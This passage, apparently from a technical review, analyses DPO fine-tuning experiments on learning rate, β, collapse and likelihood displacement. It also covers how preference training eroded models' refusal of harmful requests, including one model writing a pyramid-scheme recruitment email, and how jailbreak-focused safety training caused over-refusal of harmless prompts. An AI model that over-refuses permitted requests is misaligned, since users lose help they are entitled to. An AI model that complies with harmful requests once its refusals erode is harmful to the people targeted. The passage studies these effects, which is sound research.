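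One reason is that models often generate text by picking the most likely option. In the worked example, the nonsense response overtakes the chosen one after about 8.4 units. A policy that always gives its most likely response would answer properly at 8 units and write nonsense at 9, although the two probabilities change little between those points. A refusal rate measured with such a policy could also fall sharply if many prompts switched to a different response at about the same distance.

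Errors also accumulate over a long response. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the response, a 500-token response fails about 39% of the time, and at 1% per token it fails more than 99% of the time. A modest change in token probabilities could therefore eliminate nearly all of a model's accuracy on problems that need long responses, while the model still does well on those that need short ones.

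A sudden fall in a test score is therefore weak evidence of overshoot. A better test is to halve the learning rate and double the number of steps, which should do about the same damage if distance is the cause but avoid it if overshoot is. Varying the learning rate with a fixed number of steps changes both the distance and the step size, so it can show that high rates do harm but not which mechanism is responsible.

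## Controlled experiments on learning rate and task performance

*Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a high learning rate can make DPO collapse. The researchers tried to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to reason about mathematics like a much larger one. They first ran three epochs of SFT on about 78,000 of the larger model's correct solutions, taken from an open dataset. They then ran one epoch of DPO on about 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

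These data make damage more likely partly because the solutions come from another model. The pairs are therefore off-policy, and the squeezing effect should be strongest with such pairs. The solutions can also be up to 19,000 tokens long, so small errors can accumulate over many tokens. Xu and colleagues tracked accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by sampling four solutions to each problem.

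### Three settings of β and the learning rate

Xu and colleagues first compared three runs. In each, the learning rate rose to the value in the table over the first tenth of training, then fell steadily to zero.

| β | Highest learning rate | β × learning rate | Best accuracy | Rest of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1e-6 | 1e-9 | about 80.9% | Collapsed |
| 0.01 | 1e-7 | 1e-9 | about 80.3% | Stable |
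| 0.1 | 1e-8 | 1e-9 | about 78.3% | Stable |

The run with β = 0.001 learned the most before it failed. Its accuracy then fell, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both dropped sharply, and the size of its updates surged. Xu and colleagues often saw the same pattern when they had tuned the learning rate poorly.

They chose the three learning rates to make the first updates about the same size. On that basis, they concluded that a larger β makes training more stable but limits the accuracy it can reach. This conclusion depends on how they measured the updates.

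### Did the three runs take equal steps?

Xu and colleagues plot a "gradient step size", which they define as the norm, or overall length, of the parameter update. With plain gradient descent, the first updates in the three runs would match, because β multiplies the DPO gradient and the product of β and the learning rate is the same in each run. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked whether the gradient scales with β in a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

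But Xu and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels the scale of the gradient. The first updates should therefore depend on the learning rate and hardly at all on β, so the run that collapsed should have started with steps about 100 times larger than those in the run with β = 0.1. This would not hold if the gradients were small enough for ε to dominate, but that is unlikely here. Xu and colleagues set ε to 1e-8, while the gradients that Kruzhilov measured at β = 0.001 averaged about 8e-6 per parameter, though on a different model and dataset.

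The plotted quantity may instead be the learning rate times the gradient norm, which would match across the three runs even if AdamW's actual updates did not. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they computed it. The surge during the collapse is consistent with either quantity, because AdamW's updates also grow temporarily when gradients suddenly become larger.

If the actual updates differed, the three runs differ in learning rate as much as in β. Over the 1,661 steps, a parameter whose gradient kept the same sign would move by about 0.0008 in the run that collapsed and by about 0.000008 in the run with β = 0.1. The run with β = 0.1 may have stayed stable mainly because its parameters hardly moved. Its best accuracy was less than 2 points above the starting model's 76.7%, which was measured in a separate evaluation with 16 samples per problem.

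Even if their first steps had been equal, the runs would soon have differed. A gap of 20 between log-ratios reduces the gradient weight σ(−m) to 0.12 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.495 at β = 0.001. The run with the smallest β also had the highest learning rate, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the slower decline in the weight.

### Changing only the learning rate

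Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning rate in other DPO runs. At β = 0.001, they tried learning rates of 1e-7, 2e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6 with the same starting model, data and number of steps. The best was 2e-7, which reached about 82.3% at step 1,000. At 1e-6, five times higher, the run peaked at about 80.9% and collapsed.

In a sweep of the same four rates at β = 0.01, 2e-7 was again the best, with a peak of about 81.2% at step 1,600. Plain gradient descent would need a learning rate ten times higher at β = 0.001 than at β = 0.01 to take the same first step. The best rate was the same at both values, as expected if AdamW had removed most of β's effect on step size, but a grid of four rates gives only rough support for this explanation.

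These sweeps don't show whether the damage came from the total distance the weights moved or the size of each step, because Xu and colleagues did not lengthen the low-rate runs to match the distance. Their figures allow a crude comparison, using the sum of the learning rates over all steps as a proxy for distance. That sum reached about 0.00014 by step 1,000 in the 2e-7 run and by around step 220 in the 1e-6 run. If only distance mattered, the 1e-6 run should have had an accuracy near 82% at that point, but its recorded peak was more than a percentage point lower.

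That suggests large steps do some extra harm, but the evidence is weak. Sampling noise with four solutions per problem is around half a point, and a brief peak could fall between two evaluations. Peak scores also overstate a run's performance. When Xu and colleagues re-tested their best DPO checkpoint with 16 samples per problem and different evaluation software, it scored 81.3%.

*GAW-PO* (2026) instead fixes the learning rate at 1e-5 and tests seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002. Average benchmark performance under standard DPO was best near β = 0.02. It was clearly worse at 0.01 and fell rapidly at 0.005 and 0.002. Xu and colleagues got their best DPO result at β = 0.001, but with a learning rate 50 times lower. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't give a common formula, but they fit the idea that a run can tolerate a low β if the learning rate is also low.

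### A loss that pushes less on rejected responses

Xu and colleagues wanted to learn quickly at a high learning rate without collapse. They started from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. SimPO was no more stable in their runs. A run with β = 2 and a learning rate of 5e-7 collapsed, and one with β = 10 and a learning rate of 3e-7 collapsed somewhat later.

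As SimPO's β approaches zero, its equivalent of σ(−m) becomes the same for every pair and stops changing during training. Up to a constant factor, what remains is the chosen response's log-probability per token minus the rejected one's. Xu and colleagues kept this simple form and added a weight α to the rejected term. They call the method Reinforcement Distillation (REDI). For one pair, with |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

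loss = −log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| + α · log π(y_l | x) / |y_l|

At α = 0 the model only imitates correct solutions. At α = 1 it pushes down on incorrect solutions as hard as it pushes up on correct ones. Xu and colleagues tested several combinations:

| α | Learning rate | Result on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1e-6 | Peaked near 80.8%, then collapsed |
| 1.0 | 2e-7 | More stable, 81.7% at the best checkpoint |
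| 1.0 | 1e-7 | No collapse, but a lower peak than at 2e-7 |
| 0.8 | 1e-6 | No collapse, 81.7% at the best checkpoint |
| 0.5 | 1e-6 | Peaked near 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 2e-6 | Slightly higher peak, with occasional spikes in the updates |
| 0.2 | 1e-6 | Stayed near the starting model's accuracy |

The first three rows repeat the DPO result with a different loss. The run at 1e-6 was the most accurate of the three in the first 200 steps, then collapsed.

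In the fourth row, cutting α from 1 to 0.8 at the same learning rate prevented the collapse. Because AdamW rescales the combined gradient, this cut changed the direction of the updates much more than their length. The learning rate at which the model collapsed therefore depended on how strongly training pushed against rejected responses, which the squeezing effect gives a reason to expect. Each result comes from a single run, however, so the threshold may not lie between 0.8 and 1.

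The successful run also showed harmless likelihood displacement. The log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions both fell steadily while accuracy rose. Tokens that had high probability under the starting model tended to gain probability or lose little, while unlikely tokens tended to lose more. The correlation between a token's initial log-probability and its later change was 0.46. In the runs that collapsed, the log-probabilities fell sharply instead.

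Averaged over five sets of mathematics and science problems, the best REDI configuration scored 48.3%, compared with 47.2% for the best DPO run and 41.9% for the starting model. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that training with this loss converges, but it is weak evidence that real runs will, because it assumes plain gradient descent and a loss with a finite minimum. The runs used AdamW, and for any α above zero the loss can decrease without limit because the log-probability of the rejected response has no lower bound.

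### How wide is the safe range?

A learning rate can also be too low. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes using DPO with LoRA to train Ministral-8B to judge legal answers. Raising the rate from 5e-6 to 2e-5 improved accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%, because the model learned too slowly at the lower rate to finish in three epochs. The sweep used one random seed, but the 3.2-point improvement is several times the 0.6-point spread across three seeds for a later version of the model. At 5e-5, only 2.5 times the useful rate, the gradient norm spiked on pairs involving refusals, which is a sign of instability but does not by itself amount to collapse.

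In some tasks, a higher learning rate strengthens the intended change. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep for models that edit molecules to improve their chemical properties. Higher rates generally raised the success rate and made the edited molecule less similar to the original. A larger β had the opposite effect. A developer would therefore consider the higher rates harmful if they wanted cautious edits rather than large improvements.

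The same disagreement appears in general-purpose models. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a grid of learning rates and β values. They scored each model on four chat tests judged by another language model and on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4e-7 gave the best overall chat score, and a rate five times higher, 2e-6, gave the best overall score on the other tests, both at β = 0.01.

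For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst DPO settings differed by about 295 Elo points (the scale used to rate chess players) in head-to-head chat comparisons, so the best would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. Good settings improved on the SFT model by 176 points, while the worst made it worse than it was before DPO. Because the grid also varies β, the gap does not measure the effect of the learning rate alone, and a low chat rating is a milder failure than incoherent text.

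Mahadik and colleagues also estimated that the best learning rate for chat rose as models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then declined up to 14 billion. A developer who tunes DPO on a small model and copies the settings to a large one may therefore use too high a rate. The loss on held-out preference pairs would be a poor safeguard, because at 0.6 billion parameters the setting with the lowest held-out loss had the worst chat score.

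### A tool-calling agent that lost its skills

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, applied DPO to an agent that answers customers and operates software on their behalf. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, handled 375 simulated tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking services. Tang made 161 preference pairs from its own successes and failures on those tasks and trained it with LoRA in 16 configurations. Three of them show the range of outcomes:

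| Configuration | β | Learning rate | Steps | Final preference margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.20 | 5e-6 | 100 | 2.83 | Average reward rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| Longer training | 0.20 | 5e-6 | 150 | 3.93 | Banking reward fell to 0.01 |
| Longer training at a higher rate | 0.15 | 8e-6 | 150 | 5.05 | Severe loss of ability in airline and retail |

The run that failed on banking used the same learning rate as the deployed model and differed only in the number of steps, so its failure is not evidence about the learning rate. The drop in performance is also small in absolute terms, because the agent was already bad at banking. A reward of 0.01 over 97 tasks is equivalent to about one success, compared with about seven for the deployed model.

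The third configuration had the highest learning rate and did more damage, but it also had a smaller β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The 16 configurations vary β, the learning rate and the number of steps without covering every combination, so they don't cleanly isolate the effect of any one of the three.

The ordering fits an explanation based on how far each run could move the model. Measured by learning rate times number of steps, the second run could move 1.5 times as far as the deployed model and the third 2.4 times as far. Repetition may also have contributed. With eight pairs per step, 100 steps cover the small dataset about five times and 150 steps more than seven times. The preference margin kept growing as the agent got worse, and in both damaged runs the chosen responses had become less likely than under the reference model.

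### A sweep of β and a loss that persisted

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports sudden changes in ability under DPO, and a loss of ability that persisted after the setting that seemed to cause it was removed. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, using LoRA at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run lasted 200 steps, with four pairs per step and a learning rate of 5e-5.

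Pollanen wrote only 14 "probes" and measured, for each, how much more log-probability per token the model gave to the right answer than to the wrong one. Three probes covered logic, three arithmetic, four output format and two negation, and the other two tested the model's tendency to agree with false claims.

In Mistral-7B, the average logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, with values between 0.04 and 0.16. At the other β values it was negative, as low as −0.65. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition, like water freezing. The average covers only three probes, so it is weak evidence about logic in general. At β = 0.010 the individual scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model preferred the wrong answer on two of the three. Changing the random seed could also flip the sign of the average. Pollanen describes the logic score as strongly negative at β = 0.02,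 where accuracy on a standard arithmetic test peaked, but the reported value is −0.02.

LLaMA-2-7B changed less, and its logic score stayed negative across the sweep. To check whether the updates had been too small, Pollanen tried learning rates of 1e-5, 5e-5 and 2e-4, a 20-fold range, at three values of β. The logic score remained negative in all nine runs, each with a single seed. These runs tested whether a higher learning rate could repair a missing ability. Because the model already failed at logic and Pollanen reports no other scores from these runs, they don't test whether a higher rate destroys existing abilities and are not evidence that DPO is safe at high rates.

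The persistent loss appeared when Pollanen compared two training schedules for Mistral-7B that both ended at β = 0.01. One group of runs trained for 200 steps at that value. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second, which also had lower format scores. Pollanen concludes that training at a high β causes damage that lowering β does not undo.

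Another explanation is that the second group trained for twice as long. At the same learning rate it could move about twice as far, and in Tang's agent a 50% increase in steps coincided with serious damage. A control group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would separate the effect of β from that of extra training, but the experiment did not include one. The statistical evidence is also modest, with a p-value for logic of 0.03 in one test and 0.06 in another.

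Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but in the standard derivation a larger β weakens that pressure. Pollanen's "high-pressure" runs would therefore usually count as the more cautious ones. *GAW-PO* follows the standard interpretation and reports that performance broke down at small values of β.

Pollanen's reading can be right for some optimisers. When Kruzhilov trained with plain gradient descent and a very small β, the gradients were so weak that the model stayed close to its starting point. The model diverged most from the reference model at an intermediate value, β = 0.002. AdamW, which Pollanen used, hides most of this effect until β is very small.

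Pollanen's own measurements do not settle the question. The final preference margin for Mistral-7B was 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. If those figures include the factor β, as the margin in the DPO loss does, the gap between log-ratios shrank from 2,800 to 83 as β rose, which supports the usual reading. If they exclude it, the gap grew from 1.4 to 8.3, which supports Pollanen's reading.

### Why one small model was barely affected

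Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that the learning rate had almost no effect on accuracy. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. At β = 0.2, accuracy was 89.75% with a learning rate of 5e-6 and 89.61% with 2e-5. The development set had about 40,000 examples, so a difference of 0.14 points could be due to chance.

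Feng and Yang tested only a four-fold range of learning rates, which may not have reached the rates at which their model fails. The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation, because all their rates were at least five times higher than the one at which Xu and colleagues' model collapsed. In that study, a five-fold change was enough to separate success from failure. But learning rates don't transfer directly between models of different sizes, and Feng and Yang averaged each update over 128 pairs, compared with Xu and colleagues' 32.

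The task probably matters more. Feng and Yang's model chooses between two labels, with the correct one as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. Any probability that the wrong label loses must go to the correct one, so likelihood displacement cannot occur. Errors also cannot build up in a single label as they can over thousands of tokens of mathematical reasoning.

The loss itself is close to ordinary supervised training. Feng and Yang write it without a reference model, as

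loss = −log σ( β · ( log P(correct) − log P(wrong) ) )

When two labels have probabilities that add up to one, this loss is exactly the supervised loss at β = 1. At β = 0.2, it still pushes the model in the same direction as the supervised loss on every example. DPO applied to GPT-2 without an SFT stage reached 89.46%, close to the 89.87% from SFT alone.

Feng and Yang began the sweep from their best SFT checkpoint, which had already trained for nine epochs on the same questions and labels. DPO continued nearly the same training after it had levelled off, so the model had little left to learn from these data. They measured only accuracy on this task, so they would not have detected damage to other abilities, such as writing coherent text.

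Feng and Yang did see a failure when they trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, an open-ended task. They ran three versions of this experiment, all at a learning rate of 5e-6. Two versions, with 97 and 65 preference pairs, produced tiny gains. The third used 325 pairs from 65 prompts and did not improve on the starting model at any epoch. Feng and Yang say this run "collapses" and blame the repetition of the same few prompts. The run also took about five times as many steps per epoch as the 65-pair version, because it had five times as many pairs.

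## Experiments on refusal, over-refusal and helpfulness

Developers often use DPO to make a model decline harmful requests more reliably, but it can have the opposite effect. Razin and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to increase its refusal rate, and the rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

### How training on refusals reduced refusal

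Razin and colleagues took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, and set aside 15% of them for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every request, so the data were on-policy. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals always counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

Both models already declined most of these requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. One request was for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in both responses, in slightly different words, but after DPO it wrote the email.

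DPO acts on the difference between two responses, and when both are refusals, that difference has little to do with refusing. This led to likelihood displacement, in which the log-probability of chosen responses fell on average by about 48 units in Llama and 59 in Gemma, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test requests, so the damage went beyond the training prompts. The trained models' replies that Razin and colleagues print are fluent, which suggests that the models had begun to comply rather than produce nonsense. The experiment did not measure general abilities, so it cannot show whether the models lost anything besides refusal.

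### Displacement with single words

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse. To find out how little it takes to produce the catastrophic kind, they trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short SFT stage, each model received 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. The table shows four of the word pairs they tested:

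| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None among the notable gains |

Razin and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-7 and got similar results with 5e-8 and 5e-7. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable training could not explain the displacement. At least five of the ten runs in each configuration remained. Their mathematical analysis also assumes an infinitely small learning rate, so displacement does not require a high one.

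The table records the largest fall between any two steps, not the change over the whole run, so its figures are less alarming than they look. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25 that gain had disappeared, and a variant of "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 instead. In the Llama runs with "Sure" as the chosen word, "Sure" was on average 0.86 more likely after 100 steps than at the start. The shift towards an opposite answer was real but temporary in these runs. The refusal experiment ran for far fewer steps, so longer training might have changed its result in either direction.

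These shifts can be explained by how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*, and each token has its own list of the same length, the *unembedding*. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

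Suppose each unembedding had only two numbers, the first for negative meaning and the second for everyday use, with (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". The direction of the update is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). Moving one unit in this direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The update correctly separates "No" from "Never", but "Yes" gains the most because it is an everyday word and lacks the negative meaning that "Never" has more strongly than "No".

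Measurements on the real models support this account. For all six word pairs in the main experiment, most of the update direction was perpendicular to the chosen word's unembedding. With "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part was 3.14 long and the parallel part only 0.16.

### A similarity score for preference pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They named it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes while reading the chosen response, one for each token, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

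CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

where the angle brackets stand for an inner product and ‖S⁺‖² for the squared length of S⁺. The inner product estimates how much the push against the rejected response drags the chosen one down with it. The squared length estimates how much the push in favour of the chosen response raises it. A higher score therefore predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

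Take a chosen response with S⁺ = (3, 1), so that the squared length is 10:

| Rejected response | S⁻ | Inner product with S⁺ | CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different from the chosen response | (0, 3) | 3 | −7 |
| Similar to it | (3, 0) | 9 | −1 |
| Similar and twice as long | (6, 0) | 18 | 8 |

The last row shows that length can inflate the score. Hidden embeddings in current models tend to point in broadly the same direction, so each extra token in the rejected response usually adds to the inner product. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score for the refusal data.

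In the full theory, each pair of tokens has its own coefficient, which can be positive or negative. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets examined, but a substantial minority were negative.

The simplified score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large set of general chat preferences, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. These runs also used a learning rate of 1e-7, and results were similar at 5e-8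 and 5e-7.

In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and repeated the training. Refusal rates rose instead of dropping, and they rose more than when all the pairs were kept and an SFT term was added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

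The filtered runs also show that a fall in the chosen response's probability need not reduce refusal. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 28 in Llama and 46 in Gemma, yet both models refused more often. Gemma's drop was more than three quarters as large as in the original run, which had cut refusal by 26 points. The lost probability presumably went to other ways of refusing. A developer who tracked only the log-probability of chosen responses would have struggled to tell the harmful run from the useful one.

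### How much did the learning rate contribute?

The refusal experiment used a learning rate of 5e-6, 50 times the rate in the single-word experiments. Razin and colleagues tried 1e-7, 5e-7, 1e-6, 5e-6 and 1e-5, and chose the largest rate at which the loss ended lower than it began. The only larger rate they tried, 1e-5, was twice as high and failed this test.

They report refusal rates only for a learning rate of 5e-6. Displacement also occurs at low learning rates, so it does not require large steps, but this does not show that refusal would have fallen by 41 points at 1e-7. The run had only 12 steps, with about 370 training pairs, 32 pairs per step and one pass through the data, and the model would have changed much less at 1e-7.

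Twelve steps are enough to do damage partly because of the optimiser, RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does. RMSProp's running average of gradient sizes starts near zero, so with the default settings in PyTorch, the software library they used, and no warm-up period, the first step moves each parameter by ten times the learning rate.

A falling loss was the only requirement for choosing the learning rate, and the run that cut Llama's refusal rate by more than half met it. Developers who raise the learning rate until the loss stops falling could choose the same setting and see no sign of a problem in the loss.

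Razin and colleagues also trained both models on "gold" pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer that other models had written and people had labelled. Chosen responses became more likely and refusal did not drop. But a learning rate of 5e-6 failed the stability test on these data, so the gold runs used 1e-6 instead. The better result with gold pairs could come from clearer pairs, the lower learning rate or both.

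Filtering shortened training but left the learning rate unchanged. Five per cent of 370 is about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch, so one pass would take one step instead of 12. Fifteen per cent would take two steps. Part of the benefit might therefore come from stopping early, which a random sample of the same size would have tested. That explanation is weakened by another result: training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal about as much as training on the full dataset, though such pairs made up less than 30% of the data, or four steps at most. The content of the pairs evidently matters even in very short runs.

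### Refusal lost through ordinary chat preferences

A model can also lose refusals when the preference data are not about safety. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured this loss while studying another question, whether the last text a model sees in pretraining affects how it responds to later training. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

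Copies of a partly trained model, OLMo-2-1B, were each trained further on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on safety material, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO, with a learning rate of 5e-7 and β = 0.1.

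After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate then fell during DPO on two preference datasets. UltraFeedback contains AI ratings of general chat responses, and Chatbot Arena contains votes by people who compared two chatbots.

| Test set | UltraFeedback, web copy | UltraFeedback, safety copy | Chatbot Arena, web copy | Chatbot Arena, safety copy |
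|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

DPO on UltraFeedback removed about a third of the web copy's refusals at one tenth of the learning rate used in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. DPO on Chatbot Arena removed far fewer at the same learning rate as the UltraFeedback run. The Chatbot Arena run had about 160 steps, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback, so training length may explain much of the gap, but the data also differed.

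Lu and colleagues describe the loss as erosion, and the rest of their measurements fit that word better than collapse. The safety copy averaged 40.0% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning before DPO and 40.2% after it. Neither copy lost its ability to follow instructions. However, the tests could not have detected every kind of damage. The copies scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option exam, which is what random guessing would give, so their scores could hardly have fallen further. Of the four tests, only HellaSwag could have shown a large drop, because the safety copy scored over 50% on it with four options per question.

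DPO also taught the models little about the preferences. On UltraFeedback pairs that Lu and colleagues held out from training, accuracy was 49.3% for the web copy and 50.0% for the safety copy, although the preference margin had grown slightly. Refusal was a side effect that the training objective did not reward or preserve.

To check whether their comparison depended on the learning rate, Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO stage at 2e-7 instead of 5e-7. Refusal rates fell less in both copies, and the web copy's rate still fell more than the safety copy's. The final refusal rates were close, whereas at 5e-7 they had differed by about 7 points, so the safety copy's advantage had probably shrunk.

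This check changed only the learning rate, so it is the most direct evidence here that a higher rate reduces refusals more. It compares only two rates, both within the usual range for DPO. Like the sweeps on MATH-500, it cannot separate the effect of step size from that of the total distance moved.

How much refusal a model loses depends on more than how far DPO moves its parameters. In one pair of runs, Lu and colleagues found that DPO had moved the parameters of both copies by about 0.17% of the size of the original weights, yet the web copy lost more refusal from the same training. The order of the training text also mattered. A copy trained on both safety text and filtered web text lost 34.8 points on XSTest if the safety text came last and 50.7 if it came first.

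More pretraining may also make refusal less likely to erode. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from a version of the same model trained on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion. After DPO, its web copy still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests, 70.9% of BeaverTails requests and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts. Refusal may therefore erode less in a finished model than in a lightly trained one with one billion parameters.

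Training methods other than DPO can also erode refusal. Lu and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to teach the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1.

### When safety training makes a model refuse too much

DPO can strengthen refusal when each pair contrasts a safe answer with a harmful one. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built such pairs to protect models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that use tricks such as role-play to obtain harmful answers. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and rewrote each one with 20 kinds of attack to produce Egida, a dataset of 61,830 prompts.

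Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. For each model, they selected training prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer. They used that answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from another model as the chosen one. The topics and attacks used for testing did not appear in the training data. After training, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model.

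The side effect was over-refusal, and it depended strongly on the model. With close to 4,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, while the rates for the other three models changed little. Llama-3.1-70B was also the safest of the four, so some of its apparent safety may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained two of the models on up to 100,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B refused as many as 35% of the prompts in one set of harmless requests and 70% in a harder set. Qwen-2.5-72B did not refuse noticeably more even with the largest dataset.

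Training on the original Egida data hardly changed any model's scores on a suite of general-ability tests with fixed answers. However, Llama-3.1-70B's score dropped sharply on a version of MMLU in which models write out their answers. This version is scored with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with the correct one, so a refusal or a new writing style lowers the score even if the model still knows the answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspected that over-refusal explained the drop. After training on 100,000 pairs, Qwen-2.5-72B lost about 10% of its performance on the tests with fixed answers, although it had not begun to over-refuse.

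The learning rate cannot explain the contrast between the two largest models, because both trained at 1e-6 with 64 pairs per step. The two smaller models trained at 1e-7 with 8 pairs per step. Even at this lower rate, Llama-3.1-8B over-refused once the dataset was large enough. At 8 pairs per step, one pass through 50,000 pairs takes 6,250 steps, a hundred times as many as Llama-3.1-70B took for 4,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not compare learning rates for any model, so their results cannot show whether other rates would have caused less over-refusal.

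They also advise developers not to mix ordinary preference data into safety training, because every mixture they tried made attacks more successful. They base this advice only on the attack success rate, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on that measure. The ordinary preference data might also have reduced over-refusal, which would make the mixture worthwhile for some uses.

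### Losses of ability and safety at one fixed rate

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) report the clearest damage to both ability and safety scores in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*. They ran more than 300 experiments with SFT and DPO on four models of about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. Every DPO run used a learning rate of 5e-5, 700 steps and 16 pairs per step.

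The HH-RLHF and BeaverTails datasets each supplied pairs that favoured harmless responses and pairs that favoured helpful ones. The table gives selected QLoRA results for the base Mistral-7b model and its instruction-tuned version. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A model assigns the toxicity score, and a higher score means less toxic text.

| Model and DPO data | MMLU | BBH | Toxicity score |
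|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b before DPO | 0.590 | 0.395 | 1.255 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 0.484 | 0.149 | 3.199 |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 0.590 | 0.402 | −3.701 |
| BeaverTails, helpful | 0.594 | 0.418 | −9.375 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct before DPO | 0.535 | 0.385 | 1.273 |
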